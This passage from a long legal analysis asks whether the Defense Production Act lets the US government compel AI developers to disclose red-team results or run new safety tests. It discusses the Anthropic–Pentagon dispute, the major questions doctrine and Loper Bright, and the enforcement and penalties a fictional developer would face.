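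The allocation power is broader than the priority power, but Commerce has restricted its own use of it. Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may issue an allocation order only if rated orders can't secure enough supply, or if using them would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. It must first prepare a plan that includes the order's objective and its likely effect on the civilian market. It can then issue a "directive," which may require a company to take or stop an action, or to divert its facilities to another use.

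To control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market," the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt normal civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for this kind of control, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I at all.

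An order for a single test would not control general distribution, but one that kept Harrow-3 off the market until it passed the test probably would. The required findings would then be hard to make, because Harrow can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so the model is not scarce in the way a metal is. The chips that run it may be scarce, but a chip shortage is a reason to ration computing power and has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

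In his February 2026 article, Rozenshtein cited Baker's finding that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. On July 30, Trump determined under Section 101 that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential, according to Baker McKenzie. Crowell & Moring's *BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap* (2026) explains that the resulting order reserves all sales of shredded battery scrap, tungsten waste and similar materials for American buyers for a year from August 27, 2026. The order shows that the power is usable, though scrap metal fits the statute's concept of a scarce material much better than software does.

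### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I on an AI developer in its dispute with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon was already using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under a usage policy for government customers. According to Anthropic's account, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses," and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

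In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that the government could otherwise use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its technology on those terms. It was unclear whether he wanted only a contract without the two restrictions or also a model retrained to ignore them.

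Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand. He accepted that the military, not private companies, should make operational decisions, but argued that current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

The government then used procurement law instead of the DPA. On March 4 Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation stopped defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the department began removing Claude from its own systems. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Rozenshtein had already noted that the government's position was contradictory, since a DPA order would have treated Anthropic as essential while Hegseth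 was describing it as a risk.

Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's First Amendment rights. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

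Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

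These lawsuits concern procurement law and the First Amendment, so they leave open what the DPA would have allowed.

### Existing products and changed products

Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare the day after the ultimatum that Title I's reach depended on whether the government wanted a product Anthropic already made. Title I would clearly apply if the Pentagon only wanted its requests to Claude processed before other customers'. The government routinely uses the priority power to buy software and computer services.

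A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is harder to classify. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the model's weights and abilities are the same. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The rules let companies refuse a buyer who won't meet their regular terms of sale, which helps Anthropic. But Congress let the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks that broad language arguably favors the government.

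Commerce's rules weaken that last point because they reserve allocation orders mainly for cases of insufficient supply. Anthropic had plenty of Claude to sell. The Pentagon could claim a shortage of *unrestricted* Claude, but it would be conceding that unrestricted Claude is a different product. Commerce could change its rules, though Section 101(d) requires it to use the ordinary rulemaking process.

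Retraining Claude to remove its restrictions would look much more like making a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But Rozenshtein expects courts to hesitate to make a company build something "fundamentally at odds with its own product." He also sees an unsettled First Amendment question, since a developer's training choices might count as protected speech.

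The September ruling could help a developer here, even though Anthropic lost. The government won partly because the judges accepted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude." If some of the restrictions are in the model itself, removing them from the contract may not give the Pentagon everything it wants, and getting the rest would require retraining the model.

Under Rozenshtein's distinction, some safety evaluations use an existing product and others require a changed one. Officials who buy access to a released model and test it themselves are using an existing product. Their prompts may still break the developer's rules, such as a ban on asking for help with malware, which raises the argument about contract terms again. A version without safeguards is a changed product if the developer has to train it. If the developer already keeps one for internal tests, it doesn't need to retrain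 anything, but the own-use ground for refusal would apply.

A report on a test that nobody has run is not an existing product. Calling the order "technical documentation" instead of "testing services" would not change that, because the developer would still have to run the test first. The government would have a better case if it bought the model and asked for the same test report that comparable customers receive, since a company may not give rated orders worse terms than ordinary ones.

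### The Act as a threat

An official may get a test without winning any of these arguments. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth's threat only needed to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and he quotes Baker's remark that the "availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough leverage. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic did not give in, so the episode is poor evidence that the threat works on a company with strong reasons to refuse. In November 2026 a Pentagon official denied a Washington Post report that Hegseth and others had considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

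For AI testing, an implied threat might well produce a "voluntary" evaluation, much as Raimondo's warning backed the voluntary chip survey of 2021. The developer would then have no formal order to challenge, and the government would have no enforceable right to a complete or honest test. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expects that a company that received an order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, because disobeying can be a crime.

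### Which power suits which evaluation

Title I, unlike Section 705, expressly lets the government compel performance. But it works through purchases for a particular program, so it is a clumsy way to collect results from a whole industry. A pending House bill would also limit it to declared emergencies.

| What the government wants | Stronger route | How strong |
|---|---|---|
| Results, lists and transcripts of past tests | Section 705 | Strong for a genuine industry study, even if the developer sells nothing to the government |
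| Access to a released model so that officials can test it | Title I | Strong on the developer's usual terms; contested if those terms forbid the test |
| A test by a firm that sells evaluations | Title I | Strong, if the firm can get the access it needs |
| The developer's usual tests, run on another of its models | Title I | Fair if it has sold such tests; otherwise doubtful, though a quick test might pass as part of a Section 705 report |
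| A new test built to the government's design | Title I | Weak if the developer refuses, but better than Section 705 |
| A version retrained without safeguards | Title I | Very weak |

An agency that wants both old results and a new test should therefore make two separate demands. BIS could survey the developers under Section 705, and the Pentagon could use their answers to decide which test to buy and from whom.

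## Testing the demand against the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron

Congress wrote Section 705 and Title I in general terms, so a lawsuit over either would depend on how broadly a court was willing to read them. The Supreme Court has become less willing to read such language broadly. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. Since 2024, judges also no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. Under these rules, a court would probably uphold a demand for existing red-team results but reject an order to run new tests.

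### Four broad readings the Court rejected

The modern major questions doctrine rests largely on four cases from 2021 to 2023, all of which the government lost 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts listed their stakes in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

| Case | Words the government relied on | What it claimed they allowed | Scale |
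|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A ban on many evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | A nationwide shift away from coal power | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
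| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules | Canceling student debt | $430 billion |

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its eviction ban on one sentence of a 1944 public health law. The next sentence gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court thought evictions had too little in common with them. The Court also asked what would limit such a power, and whether the CDC could use it to order free grocery deliveries for the sick.

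The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had regulated workplace hazards for half a century without ever requiring vaccination. The Court saw COVID-19 as an everyday danger that people also faced at home, in schools and at sporting events. In the coal case, the EPA had based its emissions limits on how cleanly an individual plant could run until 2015, when it relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to move production from coal plants to cleaner ones. Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes.

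In the student loan case, the Court relied mostly on ordinary meaning. It thought "modify" meant a modest change, and used the major questions doctrine to support that conclusion.

A court applying the doctrine first asks whether the government is claiming an extraordinary power, and it looks for clear authorization only if the answer is yes. The Supreme Court has never given a formula for the first step, and The Daily Signal's *Conservative Justices Wrestle With Distinction Between Presidential and Bureaucratic Authority* criticizes the lines between major and minor questions as "hardly crystalline." In its opinions, the Court repeatedly points to the same signs: economic and political significance, a power the executive has not claimed before, a new use of an old statute, and a Congress that has considered the matter without acting.

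A question can be major without involving large sums of money. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), which the Court later counted among its major questions cases, the Attorney General tried to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted suicide law. Only a few dozen patients a year used that law, but the moral and political dispute over assisted suicide was national.

### Scoring a demand for existing results

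The 2024 reporting proposal was tiny by the standards of these cases. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as expecting it to affect a few "well-resourced technology companies." BIS estimated that it would involve at most 15 companies and 5,000 hours of work a year in total. Even at $500 an hour, that work would cost $2.5 million a year, one twenty-thousandth of the figure in the eviction case.

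Mehra thinks the cost could be economically significant because companies would have to hire compliance staff and might have to delay their products, though she acknowledges that specific figures are not readily available. Delay is the more serious worry, but BIS did not propose to make companies wait for approval before releasing a model.

A challenger would do better to ask what else the government could demand on the same reading, as the Court did in its grocery example. If a product's hazards count as a capability of the industrial base, Commerce could ask any company about the dangers of anything it makes. That power would be broad, but limited to demanding information.

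The demand's political significance is harder to judge. Mehra counts 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, of which 80 became law, so people disagree about how to govern the technology. But the doctrine concerns the importance of the power the government claims, and a reporting demand would settle little of that disagreement. The reports might still lead to regulation, so a challenger could reasonably argue that the demand was a first step toward it.

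Whether the demand is new depends on how one describes it, because it uses a familiar method, the compulsory survey, to collect something new, safety test results. *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), decided on the same day as the OSHA case, helps the government. The Court allowed a vaccine requirement for health workers at facilities that received Medicare and Medicaid money, although the health secretary had never required vaccination that way. The secretary had long set detailed safety conditions for those facilities, and the Court treated the new one as an extension of that work. BIS would want a judge to see red-team questions as a similar extension of its surveys.

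The Act's age does less to help a challenger because the sentence on industry studies dates only from 2003. A challenger would reply that the sentence's sponsors saw it as a minor clarification. The Court has often repeated Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes," meaning that it does not grant major powers through minor provisions. A system for supervising AI would require a major power, but a questionnaire for 15 companies is much smaller in scope.

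Congress's inaction is also weak evidence. According to Mehra, members had introduced more than 120 AI bills by January 2025, and Congress had passed only a handful, mostly to promote research. That record shows that Congress had not settled on a policy, which is different from considering mandatory reporting and rejecting it, as Congress had done with limits on carbon emissions before the EPA acted.

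Most of these signs suggest that the demand is not a major question. If a court disagreed, the government could still cite explicit language in Section 705, which names "information" and "reports" and applies to "any person." But the section does not mention danger to the public, so the purpose of the demand would remain its weak point.

### Scoring an order to run new tests

An order to test might not cost much either. If 15 developers each spent $5 million a year on government-designed tests, the total would be $75 million. But a court would have reasons besides cost to treat the order as major.

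No President is known to have used Section 705 to make a company run an experiment. A reading that allowed this would also cover crash tests and clinical trials, the kind of consequence that troubled the Court in the eviction case. The pending bill for government testing before release is weak evidence that its sponsors think the government lacks that power now.

The timing of a test could matter more than its price. If a developer had to finish testing before releasing its model, the government would influence when products reached the market, and a month's delay could cost the company far more than the test. Such an order would resemble a licensing system much more than Biden's reporting demand did.

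Rozenshtein applies the major questions doctrine to the Act's compulsory purchasing power and reaches a similar conclusion. He calls the DPA "an explicit economic-direction statute," so the government can show that Congress authorized some compulsion. But he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. Demanding a test that nobody has designed yet goes far beyond such access.

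| Sign of a major question | Demand for existing results | Order to run new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Economic weight | Very low | Low, but much higher if release must wait |
| Political weight | Moderate | Moderate, or high if release must wait |
| Power not claimed before | Moderate; the method is old but the subject is new | High |
| Old statute put to a new use | Low to moderate | High |
| Congress has considered the matter without acting | Weak evidence | Somewhat stronger evidence |
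| Clear words, if the question is major | Good for the method, doubtful for a public safety purpose | None in Section 705; disputed in Title I |

### The tariff ruling

Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all American trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a President respond to foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. The law allows the President to "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them.

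The six justices disagreed about the reasoning, and Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes them as sharply fractured. Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Rozenshtein's statement that the Court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs is therefore a little too simple. Lower courts are bound by what the six justices said about the text but not by three justices' views on the doctrine, which are only a strong hint.

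Even those three did not agree on what the doctrine is. It could be a rule that Congress must speak clearly, or one of several tools for finding a statute's best meaning (Venable, 2026). Gorsuch takes the first view and would not find an extraordinary power in "broad or general" language. Barrett takes the second. She has compared the executive to a babysitter who is told to make sure the children have fun and takes them to an amusement park for two days. The parent's instruction might cover the trip, but most parents would not have meant it.

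The difference between Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches could affect a close case about reporting. "Information" is a general word, so Gorsuch might want more specific language if he thought the question was major. Barrett would accept less obvious clues, and the government could cite the history of the 2003 amendment and decades of surveys. The two would probably agree that a power to request information does not include a power to order tests.

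Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in effect, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago, and warned that Presidents could use emergencies to take over Congress's powers. Section 705 doesn't require a declared emergency, so this part of his opinion does not apply to it directly. But the government could no longer count on winning a broad reading just by arguing that Congress wrote the Act for a crisis.

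### Whether the doctrine binds the President himself

Before the tariff case, the courts of appeals had split on this question. In 2021 Biden ordered federal contractors, which employed about a fifth of American workers, to have their staff vaccinated. He relied on a purchasing law that lets the President issue directives he "considers necessary." In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine and ruled against him. In *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine did not apply to Presidents, partly because a President, unlike an agency, is directly accountable to voters. Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was over.

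Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett have now applied the doctrine to a President, in the tariff case. The three dissenters, Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted that Trump needed clear authorization, according to Gorsuch. They thought he had it, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway. The case offers little support for the argument that Presidents are exempt.

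Whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President matters less for AI than it did for tariffs. Biden told Commerce to collect the reports, so a developer would normally sue over the survey or rule that BIS issued, and the doctrine has always applied to agencies.

### Whether national security is an exception

The government's better argument comes from Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court case about the fees that subsidize phone and internet service. The New Republic quotes his view that the major questions doctrine "does not translate" to national security and foreign policy. He reasoned that Congress usually means to give Presidents flexibility in those fields. No other justice joined that opinion, but Thomas and Alito joined his tariff dissent, which proposed a similar exception for foreign affairs. A supporter of that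 dissent, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), agreed that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Roberts answered that the argument failed for tariffs, whatever its merit for other powers, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the peacetime power to impose them. Gorsuch proposed a more general test, under which the doctrine would apply with less force where the President has his own constitutional power over the subject, such as command of the armed forces. A foreign policy reason for acting would not be enough.

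Under Gorsuch's test, the result would depend on which red-team results the government wanted:

- If the Army were deciding whether to use a model in combat, the President's role as commander in chief would give him a plausible claim to some flexibility.
- If officials feared that foreign spies would steal a model's weights, he could cite his responsibility for foreign affairs, but he would still be demanding records from an American company.
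- If officials feared that an American amateur would use a chatbot to make a pathogen, it is hard to see which power of his own the President would be using.

Mehra suggested in January 2025 that an order framed as a response to foreign adversaries would be less vulnerable under the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh's approach supports her view, but Gorsuch's would make that framing much less useful.

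*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) also shows the limits of a military justification. The Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, although he said a strike would endanger the troops. The DPA allowed the President to requisition property at the time, but the government told the Court that the Act's procedures were too cumbersome. A President who found Section 705 too narrow for AI testing and claimed the power without it would face a similar objection.

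*Consumers' Research* also makes it harder for a developer to argue that Congress unconstitutionally gave away its power. The Court kept its lenient test, which requires Congress only to set a general policy and the boundaries of the authority it grants. Section 705 does that through its purposes and conditions. The Yale law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Court has less reason to adopt a stricter test now that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference address the same concern.

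### What six justices said about the text

Justice Kagan and the justices aligned with her joined the part of the tariff opinion that interprets IEEPA's text, so any court must take that part seriously. IEEPA lists nine things a President may do to imports, including investigate, block and prohibit them. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if Congress had also wanted to allow tariffs, it would have mentioned them, as it does in other trade laws.

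A developer resisting a new test could make nearly the same argument. Section 705 lists information, reports, record-keeping, inspection and testimony, but not testing, which Congress names separately in other laws. The government might answer that running a test is less intrusive than letting officials search the company's premises, so the larger power should include the smaller. The Court also rejected that kind of reasoning when the government argued that a tariff is milder than a complete ban on imports. The majority replied that a tariff is different in kind.

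For existing results, the same method favors the government, because it needs no power beyond those on the list.

The majority also discussed *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Court had let President Gerald Ford charge license fees on imported oil. The trade law in that case allowed him to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. The majority called this "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" and noted that IEEPA had nothing like it. Section 705 has similar language, since it covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion." Title I is even closer, since it lets the President allocate services as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate."

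That passage is probably the most useful in the opinion for a government lawyer, but the oil law also referred explicitly to import duties, so fees were already close to its subject. Similar wording has failed in other cases. The law in the student loan case let the Education Secretary act as he "deems necessary," and the contractor mandate rested on what the President "considers necessary." Discretionary wording seems to help when an official chooses among the kinds of steps the statute describes, but much less when he wants to take a different kind.

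### Who decides what "national defense" means

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. BIS could have argued under that rule that "national defense" might include a study of AI hazards, and that judges should defer to its interpretation. The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

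The case involved another part of the Commerce Department, and the dispute somewhat resembled one over AI tests. A fishing law let the government make boats carry observers to collect data. The National Marine Fisheries Service decided that herring boats also had to pay for the observers, at up to about $710 a day, though the law had no such provision for that fleet. The lower courts deferred to the agency and upheld the rule. The Supreme Court told those courts to work out the law's best meaning themselves and left open who should pay.

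A court would now do the same with "national defense," "industrial base" and "capabilities." It could read those terms broadly or narrowly, but it could not choose the broad reading just because BIS preferred it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposed rule less than three months after *Loper Bright* and explained it less carefully than the new legal standard required. To define "national defense," BIS quoted the first sentence of the statutory definition but left out the second, which includes critical infrastructure protection, the best support for demanding red-team results on cyberattacks. BIS also argued that the DPA links defense to the international competitiveness of American industry. Congress did make that finding, but a judge would decide independently how much it adds to the power in Section 705. In a new notice, BIS should quote the whole definition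 and explain which part covers each question.

*Loper Bright* still leaves room for agency judgment where Congress expressly gives an agency a choice, as it sometimes does with words such as "appropriate". Judges then decide how far the delegation extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh thought that this independent review, together with the major questions doctrine, had "substantially mitigated" concerns about broad grants of power, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

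### What "in his discretion" and past surveys add

Section 705 gives the President that kind of choice, but only over part of the inquiry. Suppose BIS is studying whether commercial models are secure enough for military logistics. It demands transcripts of a developer's cyberattack tests, and the developer objects that summaries would be enough. How much detail officials need is a judgment about what information is "appropriate," so a court should accept BIS's answer if the agency gives a sensible reason.

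Suppose BIS wants the transcripts to decide whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers. The developer would then object that the study has nothing to do with the industrial base's ability to support the national defense. BIS's discretion over the information does not settle that objection, because the court has to decide what the study may be about. That discretion also does not settle whether a power to "obtain" information includes making someone run a test.

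Commerce's long practice also matters, because the Court said in *Loper Bright* that an executive interpretation deserves particular respect if officials adopted it at about the time Congress passed the law and have kept to it since. BIS counts its surveys from 1986, which is much too late to show what Congress meant in 1950 but early enough to show what it meant in 2003.

This history strongly supports requiring companies with no defense contracts to answer questions. It gives less support to questions about security weaknesses and almost none to a standing duty to report safety results, and it weighs against an order to run tests. No earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and in the tariff case the Court treated that as strong evidence that the power did not exist. A developer could likewise argue that nearly four decades of surveys without a known order to run tests is strong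 evidence that the government has no power to issue one.

### How each demand would probably fare

If the justices who decided the tariff case heard a challenge to a reporting demand, the government would have more than one way to reach five votes. Kagan and Sotomayor read broad statutes generously in all four earlier cases, and Jackson joined them in the student loan case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have favored a weaker doctrine when a President acts on foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh would extend that to national security. An order to run safety tests would get less support. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have just agreed that when a statute lists powers in detail, the absence of a power from the list counts against the President. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito could not easily treat a domestic safety test as foreign policy.

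The percentages below are rough judgments. They assume that the DPA is in force and that the company can't prove its claim of pretext.

| Demand | Main difficulty | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey of existing results on the security and reliability of models the military uses or may buy | Little, if BIS documents the military use | About 90% |
| One-time survey of all existing results, including help with biological weapons | Connecting the hazard to defense supply | About 75% |
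| Standing quarterly duty like the one BIS proposed in 2024 | The same, with less precedent | About 60% |
| Order to rerun an automated test the developer already uses | Whether a quick test counts as preparing a report | About 40% |
| Order under Section 705 to build and run a new test | No words in the statute authorize it | About 10% |
| The same order, with release delayed until the test is finished | Government control over when products reach the market | Below 5% |

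The quarterly duty is harder to defend than the one-time survey, mainly because it looks more like regulation. BIS could improve its chances by limiting the duty to a year or two and linking each round of questions to a decision the Pentagon has to make. Similar changes would not save an order to run new tests, because Congress has not granted the power to issue one.

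## Answering, refusing and enforcing a demand

Suppose Harrow AI, the fictional developer, receives the letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with six requests and has 30 days to answer. For each request, it can comply, negotiate, sue before the deadline, or refuse and make the government take it to court.

### Complying or negotiating

Complying doesn't always end a legal dispute. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service already had the tapes that the church wanted to protect. The Supreme Court let the case continue because a judge could still order the agency to return or destroy them. Harrow could therefore answer under protest and keep challenging the demand, though officials would still know what they had read.

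Some of Harrow's answers might breach its agreements with others, such as a confidentiality agreement with an outside tester. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which protects companies that comply, should shield Harrow from damages for those breaches.

The request for transcripts is a good one to negotiate. The Bureau of Industry and Security may excuse a company if a full answer would be "unduly time intensive," so Harrow could offer summary scores and a sample of the transcripts instead. It should make an offer even if it expects to end up in court, because the Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that judges may expect a company to seek reasonable terms from the agency before complaining that a demand for reports is excessive.

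### Suing before the deadline

Harrow can sue because the demand imposes a duty on it, and a trade association can usually sue on behalf of a member in the same position. A developer could probably also challenge a survey that BIS sent to the developer's outside testers, since the answers would reveal the developer's secrets. The state attorneys general who objected to the 2023 order would have had more trouble suing, because the order required nothing of their states.

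Timing is the harder problem. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally allows suits only over "final" agency action, and only when the challenger has no other adequate remedy in court. Nobody could have sued over BIS's 2024 proposal, because it never became final. A final rule could be challenged, possibly before it was enforced. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before enforcement because they would otherwise have had to choose between making an expensive change and risking prosecution.

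A subpoena is much harder to challenge before it is enforced. Harrow can ignore it without penalty until a judge orders compliance, and it can raise its objections at the enforcement hearing. The Supreme Court dismissed an early suit over a tax summons for this reason in *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964). A federal judge in Texas took a similar view of Section 705 in *In re Compton* (1951), writing that courts could not block an investigation that Congress had authorized. That reasoning helps the government less when the dispute is about whether Congress authorized the investigation.

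A BIS survey falls between a rule and a subpoena. The government would call it a preliminary step in a study, but the survey has a deadline, and BIS's regulation makes it a crime to willfully fail to answer, even if BIS never issues a subpoena. The threat of prosecution gives Harrow a better argument for suing early than it would have against a subpoena.

Filing suit does not suspend the deadline. Harrow would need a preliminary injunction, which requires showing that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The government's promise of confidentiality would make that harm harder to prove for results Harrow already has. Harrow would have a better argument for such harm if it had to run a new test, because it probably could not recover the cost.

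### What the DPA removes from the APA

Section 709 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4559, *Public participation in rulemaking*) exempts DPA regulations from the APA's procedural rules in sections 551 through 559 of Title 5, but restores most of the requirements that matter to a company. The government must publish a proposed regulation, accept comments for at least 30 days, consider all of them and respond in writing when it issues the final version. BIS accepted comments on its 2024 proposal for the minimum 30 days, from September 11 to October 11.

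Companies lose some rulemaking protections under the DPA. Ordinary rules usually take effect at least 30 days after publication, but a DPA regulation can take effect at once. Officials can also issue a temporary regulation without first taking comments if they find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make doing so impracticable. They must explain that finding and take comments before making the regulation permanent. A President who wanted red-team reports quickly could try issuing a temporary regulation, although a judge might doubt the urgency if the government had known about the danger for years.

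The exemption does not cover sections 701 through 706, which let courts review what agencies do. A developer can still ask a judge to set aside a DPA regulation because it exceeds the statute, ignores an important objection or rests on poor reasoning. Until 1992, the exemption excluded all "functions exercised" under the DPA from nearly the whole APA, including judicial review. Congress then narrowed the exclusion to regulations and to the procedural sections, which is good evidence that it meant to leave review available.

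A survey sent by letter is probably not a "regulation", so Section 709 would neither exempt it from the APA nor entitle the public to comment on it. The public could normally comment under the Paperwork Reduction Act instead.

### How the government enforces a demand

If Harrow simply refuses, the usual path has four steps:

1. BIS issues a subpoena for the information in the survey.
2. If Harrow still refuses, the Justice Department asks a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. BIS cannot go alone, because the DPA puts all litigation under the Attorney General's control.
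3. The judge hears Harrow's objections and enforces the subpoena, narrows it or rejects it.
4. If Harrow disobeys the judge's order, the court can hold it in contempt.

The government can file in any district where Harrow is found, resides or does business. Harrow has customers nationwide, so the government would have a wide choice of judges. Harrow's defenses would include the limits in Section 705 itself, a missing paperwork control number, the Fourth Amendment and possibly a free-speech objection to compelled reports. If Harrow lost, it could appeal immediately, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless a court paused the order.

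Harrow could also argue that the Obama administration's 2012 delegation does not let Commerce issue subpoenas for industry studies. The government would have some support for a broad reading in *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), where the Supreme Court let the head of a wartime price agency pass his subpoena power to district directors. But that case was about whether a statute allowed delegation, while Harrow's objection would be that the President had not delegated this power.

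The government may be able to avoid the problem by not using a subpoena. Section 706, as the U.S. Code sets it out, lets it ask a court to order compliance with any provision of the DPA. The section provides that the court "shall" grant an order once the government proves a violation, but the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that nearly identical words in a wartime price law left judges with their usual discretion. A judge could therefore refuse or limit an order against a company that had made an honest mistake.

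### What refusal could cost

Willfully refusing a lawful demand is a crime under Section 705(c), punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000, and a pending House bill would raise it to $100,000. A general federal sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, probably already allows a fine of up to $200,000 for a company convicted of this offense, because the DPA doesn't exempt the offense from it.

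Neither fine would be a significant expense for a leading developer. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, about 16 seconds of revenue would cover the $10,000 fine.

Contempt is more dangerous because a judge can keep raising the fine until the company obeys. In 2023 a judge fined Twitter for missing the deadline on a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 for the first day and doubled each day after that, so Twitter owed $350,000 when it complied three days late.

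| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in Section 705(c) | $10,000 | 16 seconds |
| Maximum under the general sentencing law | $200,000 | About 5 minutes |
| Ten days of contempt on the Twitter schedule | $51 million | About 22 hours |
| Nineteen days of contempt on the Twitter schedule | $26 billion | Nearly 16 months |

No judge would be likely to let the fine reach the last row, but no company would be likely to wait and see.

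An executive who decides to ignore the survey also risks prison, because the crime applies to "any person." The government would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which courts usually take to mean that the person knew it was unlawful. An executive who openly disputed the demand on a lawyer's advice would be a poor target for prosecution, while one who hid the letter would be a much better one.

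Lying in response to a demand is riskier than refusing to answer it. Under a separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. A developer with alarming results would be safer contesting the question in court than claiming it had not run the tests.

### The cases from the 1950s

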